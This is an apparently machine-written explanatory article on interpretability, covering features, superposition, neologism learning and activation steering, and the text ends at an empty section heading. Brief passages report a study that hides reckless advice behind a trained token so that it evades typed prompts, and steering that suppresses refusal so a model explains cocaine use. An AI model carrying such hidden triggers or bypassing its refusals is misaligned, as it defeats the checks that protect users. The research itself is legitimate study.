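# Using a model's internal representations to teach it new concepts: editing and extending learned features

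## What a concept is inside a neural network, and what counts as teaching one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. Researchers have found patterns inside networks that correspond to recognisable things, such as the mood of a film review, the Golden Gate Bridge and the state of a board game. When they strengthen, suppress or rewrite some of these patterns, the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

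Most research on a neural network's internal representations aims to explain the network or correct it. A smaller part uses the same tools for something closer to teaching, where researchers change the network's internals in the hope that it will gain a new concept. It is often unclear whether the concept is new to the network. The network may already have had the concept without using it, or it may have had all the simpler concepts that make it up. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary and a few tests.

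### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that often has a few thousand entries. One can also picture the vector as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

The embedding then goes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, present the standard design, the transformer, as a running total. If $x^l$ stands for the vectors that reach layer $l$, the layer makes two additions:

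$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention step carries information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Its many small units, called neurons, each respond to some pattern in the incoming vector and add a vector to it. Many researchers think of this step as where the model retrieves stored knowledge. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

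The model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the embedding matrix and of the matrices in the attention and feed-forward steps, and they stay the same for every input. Activations (also called the hidden state) are the numbers the model computes at each layer for a particular input. A change to an activation lasts for that run, while a change to a weight lasts until someone changes the weight again.

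Training sets the weights by a procedure called gradient descent. They start out as random numbers. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and boils the mismatch down to a single number, the loss. It then computes, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little. This rate of change is the gradient, and the program moves the weight a small step against it:

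$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With a gradient of 0.2 and $\eta$ at 0.1, the weight drops by 0.02. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody decides what any one weight is for, so nobody has a list of the ideas that a finished network contains, and researchers have to go and look. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind, on new data or rewards, for a model that has already been through all this.

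### Features as directions

Researchers look for concepts in patterns across many neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They call such a pattern a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations whose own activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" a concept.

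A feature for French text is predictive if a number computed from the activations is high on French text and low on other text. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. For the feature to be causally relevant, raising that number should also make the model's output more French, which a probe cannot establish. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the formation of a representation from its use, because information may be present in the activations without any later layer using it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale out of a similar concern. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the scale. A claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring what the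 model then does.

Even a feature that passes both checks may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A researcher can find a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

That word "direction" reflects an assumption behind most of the methods. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space, so that the activations $h$ for an input $x$ are roughly a weighted sum,

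$$h(x) \approx \alpha_1(x)\,\phi_1 + \alpha_2(x)\,\phi_2 + \dots$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present. If this holds, reading a feature is easy: project $h$ onto $\phi_i$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Writing one is easy too, since it only takes adding some multiple of $\phi_i$. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector.

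The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. It is almost impossible to refute the weak version, that some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues want researchers to make claims about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset instead. Results from word-vector arithmetic support their recommendation, since one well-known set of vectors scored 75% on analogy questions like "man is to king as woman is to queen" but under 30% on a larger test.

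### Superposition

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, and they named this superposition. It works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

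An example from *Math for AI safety* (2026) packs five features into two dimensions. The five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart, and each has length 1. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1. Projecting their sum onto direction 1 gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31, where the true value is 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The same arithmetic yields the remaining readings, and also those for a less fortunate pair:

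| Reading along | Features 1 and 2 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|
| direction 1 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| direction 2 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| direction 3 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| direction 4 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| direction 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When features 1 and 2 are present, the simple rule of ignoring any reading below zero picks out the right pair. When features 1 and 3 are present, the same rule fails because the highest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce on its own at strength 0.62, so no method could tell these two situations apart from the activations alone.

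A real model has much more room than two dimensions provide, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if a layer must hold $m$ features, with at most $k$ present at once and each readable by simple projection, the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly as $k^2 \log m$. Adding to the total stock of features therefore takes few extra dimensions, but allowing more of them to be present together takes many.

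The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction along which the network stores it. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe can read "cat" without interference from "happy" as long as it is orthogonal to "happy", but it then no longer points along the "cat" direction. Adding a probe's direction to the activations may therefore add something other than the feature.

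According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), editing one feature in a network inevitably perturbs others that share its directions. These features can be as unrelated as marine biology and abstract algebra, because a model can store concepts together if they rarely occur together. It is still unclear how far any of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks and were cautious about generalising, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise without it.

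### Having a feature and having a concept

Barez and colleagues use "concept" for the reusable unit of information that a feature stands for. The everyday sense, in which a person has or lacks a concept, is more demanding, and it is the one that matters for teaching. A system has a concept in this sense when it can sort cases with it, draw inferences from it and combine it with other ideas. A feature is at most the internal basis for these abilities. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches on the heating, so it is predictive and causally relevant. But we would not say the thermostat has the concept of cold, because it cannot infer, for example, that the pipes might freeze.

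People and machines may not have the same concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that each has some concepts the other lacks, and they expect even apparently shared concepts to differ on close inspection. Feature labels therefore deserve some suspicion, since a feature that a researcher labels "sentiment" may track something that only partly resembles sentiment.

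### Calling up, composing and adding

An intervention that seems to teach a network something can have three quite different results.

Calling up a concept means getting the model to use one it already has. If a researcher strengthens the French feature and the model starts answering in French, the model could already write French.

Composing means joining existing concepts into a new unit, which can be very useful even though the concepts it joins were already there. For example, a language model whose training text ended before the word "doomscrolling" existed would still have concepts of scrolling, bad news, compulsion and wasted evenings. A one-sentence definition, such as "compulsively reading through bad news on a screen", ties them together. Hewitt and colleagues, who mention "doomscroll" as one of the more precise recent coinages, concede that a long enough description could probably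 replace any new word. They value the word because people can build with it. Someone who has the word "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be impractical if every mention of a house required a paragraph.

Adding means giving the model a distinction it did not represent. Imagine a type of chess position in which giving up a rook is sound for some long-term reason, and a second type that resembles it closely but in which the same sacrifice loses. Imagine also a chess network with features for rooks, open lines and the safety of the king, none of which, alone or in any simple combination, reads differently on the two types. Turning the existing features up or down will not help. Something in the computation has to change so that positions which used to produce the same readings now produce different ones. (This sets aside the philosophical argument that no concept is ever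 really new.)

Whether a new concept is a composition or an addition depends on which features the network already has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine a person with very few words who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and might call the scene "sidewalktree". For a network that already has features for trees and for sidewalks, "sidewalktree" is a composition. If a network has only a sidewalktree feature, it cannot represent a tree in an open field, so giving it "tree" would be an addition.

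All of this assumes that there is a fact about which features a network has. Peng and colleagues prove that there is, provided that activations are sums of a few directions and the features occur in rich enough combinations. Under those conditions, any equally economical set of features must be the same set. As evidence, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a learned dictionary. About 70% of the features found with a dictionary of some 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. That is encouraging, but the other 30% lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, so in borderline cases, whether a feature counts as already present could depend on the tool.

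### Six tests of acquisition

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes a checklist for interpretability methods in general: a method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings, and leave the model's other capabilities intact. Together with the marks of having a concept, these requirements suggest six tests for a claim that someone has taught a network a concept.

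1. The model sorts new cases. It separates instances from near misses on held-out problems, meaning items that nobody used in making the change.
2. It draws inferences. If Maria doomscrolled until three in the morning, she was looking at a screen and probably slept badly.
3. It combines the concept with others, and can make sense of a "doomscrolling ban" or a "recovering doomscroller" without further help.
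4. It keeps the concept without outside support, such as a definition in the prompt or a vector that someone adds while it runs.
5. It keeps its other abilities.
6. It could not do these things before the change, even when prompted.

Sorting is the easiest to measure, but also the easiest to overrate. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), a benchmark, includes a passage about a website full of outrage and clickbait, with one word missing. The model has to choose "doomscrolling" over "surfing", "gaming", "misinformation" and a deliberately tempting "anti-productivity". It might get this right only because "doomscrolling" often appears near words like "outrage" and "app". Association is less help with near misses, such as someone who scrolls through holiday photographs for hours or reads grim news in a printed paper every morning, neither of which is doomscrolling.

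A model has learned a concept lastingly only if it can use the concept without outside support. With a definition in its prompt, a model may sort examples, draw inferences and combine the concept with others perfectly well, but lose all of these abilities when the conversation ends. The model's other abilities also need to be tested widely because, under superposition, an edit to a chess feature could damage abilities unrelated to chess.

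### Why prior absence is so hard to show

Five of the six tests concern what the model can do after the change. The other requires proof that the model could not do something before the change, which behaviour alone cannot provide. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. When a model fails, a better prompt might have succeeded, and no finite list of prompts can rule that out.

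Prompts can also mislead in the other direction, because a prompt that contains a definition supplies part of what is being tested. If the older language model can handle "doomscrolling" after reading the definition, it already had the component concepts, so a later intervention that installs the word combines those concepts without adding new ones. This success does not show that the model already had the word's meaning as a single unit. Investigators therefore need to record whether each prompt supplied only a question, a definition, or worked examples from which the model could infer the rule.

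Failing to find a concept inside a network, like failing to elicit it with a prompt, doesn't show that the concept is absent. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes that tested whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. Probes that tested for "my piece" and "your piece" instead reached 99%, because the network represented the board relative to whoever was about to move.

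A search for a concept can also miss it by assuming the wrong mathematical form. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map from subject to answer captures which city is a country's capital well but who runs which company poorly, although the language models had learned both. Someone who relied on the linear map would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't know who runs which company.

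An investigator can therefore report only that a particular set of prompts and probes did not find the concept. This result is stronger evidence that the concept is absent if the prompts included definitions and examples, and if the probes covered several layers, several ways of dividing up the concept, and non-linear forms. Controlling the training data would help further, because the investigator would then know what the network was trained on, though not which concepts it formed from that data. The Othello network, for example, learned to represent the board from lists of moves, without ever being shown a board.

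## Teaching a concept as a new word: neologism learning

In neologism learning, researchers add one token to a language model's vocabulary and train that token's embedding while keeping every other weight fixed. This is a good first case because it is about the smallest lasting change anyone can make to a model. If the model gains a concept it lacked, we can attribute the gain to a single vector.

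*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) was the first thorough test of the method. A forerunner, textual inversion (Gal and colleagues, 2022), personalises a text-to-image generator by learning a new word for a visual concept, such as one particular toy in a user's photographs.

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for doing this with language models, besides the convenience of short names. First, words tend to settle at a useful level of detail, whereas a full trace of a network's arithmetic is too specific to reuse and a benchmark score is too coarse to control anything with. Second, a new label, such as sentiment$_M$ with M for machine, helps prevent people from mistaking a machine's concept for the human one. Third, a new word can go into ordinary sentences, so a user can ask for an answer that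 has the new quality and is also short. When users leave the word out, they get exactly the original model, with its other abilities undamaged.

### Training one vector

The researchers freeze the model, add a token $c$, and copy its starting embedding from a word unrelated to the concept, such as "accurate" or "single". They add a request for a $c$ answer to ordinary questions, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a $c$ answer." Each question comes with a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer typical of the model's default behaviour. If the concept is islands, the preferred answer might compare a stalled career to being surrounded by water. The researchers never give the model a definition, so the embedding's meaning has to be learned from the answers.

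Training looks for the embedding $E_c$ that makes the average loss over these examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{E_c} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^+, y^-)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question with the new word in it, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss compares the current model, $\theta$, with the model at the start of training, $\theta_0$. Write

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

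for how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)]\big) \; - \; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y^+)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly each term levels off. The first term shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the second shrinks as the preferred answer itself becomes more probable.

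The second term discourages training from making the preferred answer less likely. At the start, both $\Delta$s are zero and each term equals 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.2$, the value in the position paper, and suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5. The terms fall to 0.05 and 0.13. If training instead lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 25, the gap between the two changes is still 15, so the first term is again 0.05, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. The second term rises to 2.13, which pushes training to make that answer more likely again. The position paper reports that in early experiments both answers did become less probable, and the model's text badly degraded.

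(Hewitt and Tafjord's paper prints a plus sign before the starting model's ratio in the first term. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write a minus, as above, and the position paper's explanation in words also calls for a minus.)

### Seven simple concepts

Hewitt and colleagues worked with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each of seven concepts, they built 2,100 training examples by sampling three answers to each of 700 questions from a public collection. They tested on 100 other questions. They scored four of the concepts with measures such as word counts, and used a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to grade the other three from 1 to 10. In the last column of the table, 0% means no change from Gemma's default behaviour and 100% means a match with the training answers.

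| Concept | Gemma's default | Training answers | Gap closed by the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% |
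| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% |

The average is 92%. Long answers are the clear failure, at 36% of the gap, with roughly 1,040 words compared with 1,512 in the training answers. With a loss that only trained the vector to make the preferred answers probable, the average dropped to 70%, and the result for long answers fell to 4%.

They also tried five randomly chosen concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for comparing methods of steering models. These concepts were more specific, such as references to islands or to payments and salaries. A judge rated each answer on whether it showed the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction, and combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The new words averaged 1.79, compared with 0.11 for Gemma with no mention of the concept.

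### Most of it already had a name in English

These results are good for control, but they are weak evidence that Gemma learned a new concept, because of where the training answers came from. For the seven simple concepts, the researchers had prompted a stronger model with instructions like "Be as concise as possible." For the AxBench concepts, Gemma had written the training answers after reading an English description of the concept. Those answers averaged 1.82, about the same as the answers it gave when prompted with the new words. Gemma could already express all five concepts when asked in English, so the new words called up existing abilities.

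Park and colleagues directly compared new words with English instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the English instruction 94.8%. For answers written for schoolchildren, the English instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

A trained word worked better than examples in the prompt, at least in a small model. The researchers compared the two on five of the seven concepts, leaving out long and short answers. With ten examples in the prompt instead of a trained embedding, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% with the same kind of prompt, so stronger models may benefit less from the extra training.

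The best evidence for the other side comes from the position paper's own experiments on the older and smaller Gemma 2B. When the researchers asked this model to "ensure" that an answer ran to 600–1,000 words, none of its answers to their questions did. After they replaced "ensure" with a trained word, many more answers fell within the range. In another experiment, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number. A trained word for diversity made its guesses much more varied.

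In both experiments, the frozen network could behave in ways that the English requests had failed to bring out. I wouldn't call this a new concept, since the network could already write at length or name a 3, but it does mean that English requests don't always reveal what a network can do.

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) found a similar effect with an ordinary word. They gave several open models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to continue. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy substantially more than a full description of the rule did. The name of the opposite operation, XNOR, which is about fifteen times rarer in print, had no such effect. A word that appears often enough in a model's training data can apparently convey a procedure that its definition doesn't.

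### Asking the model what the word means

The new token is part of the vocabulary, so a user can ask the model about it. Hewitt and Tafjord's team call the model's answer a self-verbalization. Since the model could easily make something up, they check the answer with a method called plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measure whether the behaviour stays the same.

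They collected two kinds of description, synonyms and longer descriptions. For the synonyms, they asked for a list. For the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and supplied the opening words of each reply so that the model wouldn't avoid the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the replies into one instruction. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best synonym for each concept closed 39%.

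| Concept | Starting word | Some synonyms Gemma gave | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | 24% | 39% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, identical | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique | 33% | 100% |
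| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, nonfunctional | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little | 24% | 127% |

Some of these synonyms fit the starting word better than the concept. "Solitary", "lone" and "isolated" are close to "single", the starting word for that embedding, but unrelated to saying "like" all the time. Similarly, "exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate". The lists may therefore partly reflect the starting words.

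The long descriptions have a different weakness. Gemma often displayed the behaviour in the replies that Gemini read. Its replies about the "like" word are full of "like", for instance, and the researchers suspect that Gemini may have picked up on this directly. A high score also doesn't make a description accurate. The description for wrong answers called for random words and strings of characters, although the training data consisted of factual errors and other flawed answers. It still scored 127%, presumably because gibberish is a very wrong answer.

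### "Lack" as a request for brevity

The team came upon the idea of plug-in evaluation by accident. They had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms such as "no", "lack" and "absence". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the work, that they took this for a negative result because they had hoped for synonyms like "concise".

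Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model.

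"A record answer" left Gemma's answers at 42.8 sentences, so the effect isn't just a reaction to any odd noun in that slot. How alien the synonym is seems more debatable, because a person might work out that an answer with a lack of content is a short answer. Gemma also builds on the research behind Gemini, so the transfer from one to the other doesn't show that machines in general share the synonym. Hewitt cautions that nobody has yet characterised when self-verbalization works, and that it may be less likely for concepts that depend less on particular words.

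### A command more than a word

The Gemma experiments trained something narrower than the understanding of someone who can recognise flattery, name it and talk about it in any phrasing. Every training example used the same request, "Give me a … answer". When the researchers varied the wording, in a test of five of the seven concepts, the average score fell from 101% to 75%. When they asked for two concepts at once, it fell to 52%. Training on sixteen phrasings, including negated ones, for about ten times as many steps raised the average to 96% for varied wording and 76% for two concepts.

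The model also couldn't produce the new word, because its token had an input embedding but no output vector. Gemma could obey a request for flattery that used the word, but it could never describe a text with it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add the missing output vector. As well as training the token on requests, they train the model to name the behaviour in a passage, judge whether a passage contains it, compare two passages, and choose which change would remove it. These tasks are much closer to how people ordinarily use a word, though the learned word is still only two vectors, about 20 kilobytes in total. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) also uses new tokens to introduce new concepts, but it lets the model's weights change, provided the new tokens appear only when the context calls for them.

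### What the frozen layers allow

Training the new vector doesn't change the layers above the embedding, so the vector can only trigger computations that those layers can already carry out. According to Berthon and colleagues, this family of methods requires the weights to already contain the circuits that the task needs.

The limit is looser than it sounds, because typed text covers only a small part of the inputs a network can accept. Text is restricted to the fixed embeddings of existing tokens, while a trained vector can lie anywhere between or beyond them. Africa and Holmes used this to hide bad behaviour. For example, they first trained a token to stand for reckless advice about extreme sports. They then fine-tuned the model on reckless answers, with the token as the instruction, so that the model would associate the recklessness with the token. Finally, they removed the token.

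When an English label replaced the new token, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32% of the time if a user typed the label. With the new token, the rate was 0.1%. On sports and finance, none of 21 typed prompts, including translations and look-alikes of the token, raised the danger score noticeably above the original model's. Attackers with access to the weights could still recover much of the behaviour in two of the three models. Because the fine-tuning changed the weights, the experiment shows where a learned word can be placed, but not what a frozen network can do with it.

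### Is "likely" the exception?

In the Gemma work, the researchers trained words for three concepts together: "short", "numerical" (containing more numbers) and "likely". An answer counted as "likely" if Gemini assigned it a higher probability, averaged over its length, than it assigned a reference answer. This last concept has no ready name in English, and it seems hard to ask a small model for it in plain words.

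Here the trained word clearly beat prompting with five examples. For "likely" alone, the model succeeded 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% with examples. The combined scores were 0.37 against 0.20 for "numerical" and "likely" together, and 0.48 against 0.39 for all three concepts. Examples worked better for "short" alone, at 92% against 74% for the trained word, and the two methods scored nearly the same on the remaining combinations.

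But "likely" overlaps heavily with "short". When the researchers asked for "short" alone, 72% of the answers were also likely, and when they asked for "likely" alone, 63% were also short. The model may have learned largely to be brief. As evidence against this, the researchers note that when they asked for answers that were both numerical and likely, only 4% were short. However, only 24% of the answers to that request were likely.

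That is still more than the 10% of answers that were likely when the request was for "numerical" alone, so the word seems to contribute something besides brevity. Part of the gain may have come from giving fewer numerical answers, since their share fell from 97% to 77%. The comparison also didn't include an English description of the concept, such as a request for the most predictable and conventional answer. "Likely" is the best candidate in this work for a concept that Gemma lacked, but a combination of brevity and blandness could explain much of the result.

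### New words for operations

Berthon and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they controlled which operations their model had been trained on. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them, reversing them or adding 1 to each. They then froze its weights and taught it two more operations, each as a new word made up of 20 trained vectors. One of the new operations replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. The other moves the last digit to the front, so that 472 becomes 247.

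Both words worked in combination with operations absent from their training, with average accuracies of 85% and 72% on pairs. They also worked with each other, although the researchers had trained them separately. The model did much better on this combination with the words than with up to 100 worked examples of each operation in its prompt. About five vectors per word were enough for the combinations seen in training, while accuracy on unseen ones peaked at around 20 and then declined.

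The odd-and-even operation combines two operations the model already knew. The first adds 1 to each digit, and the second turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0. Together they take 472 to 583 and then to 101, which is also what the new operation gives.

The shift is harder to explain away, because the new word gave the model an operation that no sequence of the seven practised ones produces. Of those seven, only reversal rearranges digits without regard to their values, and repeated reversal can't turn 472 into 247. The model may still have already had the lower-level abilities it needed. Reversing or repeating a string requires the network to copy digits from chosen positions, and the shift needs the same kind of copying with a different offset. Accuracy scores can't show whether the 20 vectors selected an offset that the frozen layers could already handle or assembled the operation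 from smaller parts.

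## Adding a concept's direction to a model's activations: steering

A trained word enters a network at the bottom, as an embedding. Steering intervenes further up. Researchers look for the direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer, $d$ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. The effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector.

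### Finding the direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on prompts that contain the concept and prompts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two cheerful prompts produce (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two neutral ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length gives $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new neutral prompt produces $h$ = (2, 1), whose projection onto $d$ is 2.0. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ adds $5d$ to $h$, giving (5, 5), whose projection is 7.0. The cheerful prompts' projections averaged 7.8, so the later layers now receive activations close to those from a cheerful prompt. Subtracting $2d$ from the original $h$ instead removes the direction, leaving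 (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero.

A probe offers a second way. Researchers train a linear one to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also describes a third way, the Recursive Feature Machine. It starts from a predictor $f$ that guesses whether an example contains the concept by comparing it with labelled examples. It then measures how sensitive the guess is to small changes in the activations, averaged over all $N$ examples:

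$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The matrix $M$ is large along directions that affect the guess. The machine uses $M$ to redefine which examples count as similar, fits the predictor again, and repeats. The concept's direction is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction to which the guess is most sensitive on average. An eigenvector can point either way, so the researchers flip it if necessary to make higher readings correlate with the concept.

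All three methods need someone who already has the concept in mind and can collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't. They compute a strength for each entry in their dictionary, with most strengths at zero, and then try to rebuild the activations from this list $a$:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\,a + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$, so that each input uses only a few entries of the dictionary. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest strengths. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction. Researchers or another language model label it from the texts that activate it most, and researchers can then steer with it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a dictionary of this kind.

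### Steering with 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the largest test of the Recursive Feature Machine in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in open language, vision-language and reasoning models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fell into five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), expert roles, moods, personas such as Ada Lovelace, and love of a particular place. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding and applying a direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

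To find the direction for fear of marriage, the researchers ask the model to comment on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts first tell the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The machine learns how the activations differ between the two halves, and the researchers add the resulting vectors to the model's activations at nearly every layer.

A vision-language model with the "conspiracy theorist" vector added explained the Blue Marble photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. Directions found in one human language also worked in others, including Chinese and Hindi. The researchers could add several vectors at once to steer towards several concepts. Steering improved some narrow skills, such as translating Python code into C++, but suppressing refusal got a model to explain how to use cocaine. Newer and larger models were easier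 to steer, though the researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

How often this works depends heavily on which token position in the prompt the activations come from. Every Llama prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reran the 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B with different choices of token. The last column below gives the results when they picked, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction.

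| Class of concept | Token used in the *Science* study | An earlier formatting token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Love of a place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded ones, because an instruction to fear snakes matters more for "What is your greatest fear?" than for "What color is the sky?" This brought the success rate to about 95%. Someone who had tried only the original token might have concluded that Llama lacked a usable representation of most fears, when the problem was how they had searched for it, as with the Othello probes.

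### Calling up by construction

The method for computing these vectors shows that they call up concepts the model already has. To get the direction for fear of marriage, the researchers first describe the fear to the model in English and record its activations. If the model couldn't understand the description, the difference in activations between the two groups of prompts would contain little worth adding. Radhakrishnan draws the same conclusion in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, saying the models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed."

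He adds that steering can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. The clearest case is suppressing refusal, since the model would refuse a plain request for the same answer. But the vector only removes the refusal, so the model must already be able to write the answer. Adding two vectors, such as "boastful" and "medievalist", comes closer to composing concepts, although an English prompt could also ask for a boastful medievalist.

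### Moving an idea to a different role

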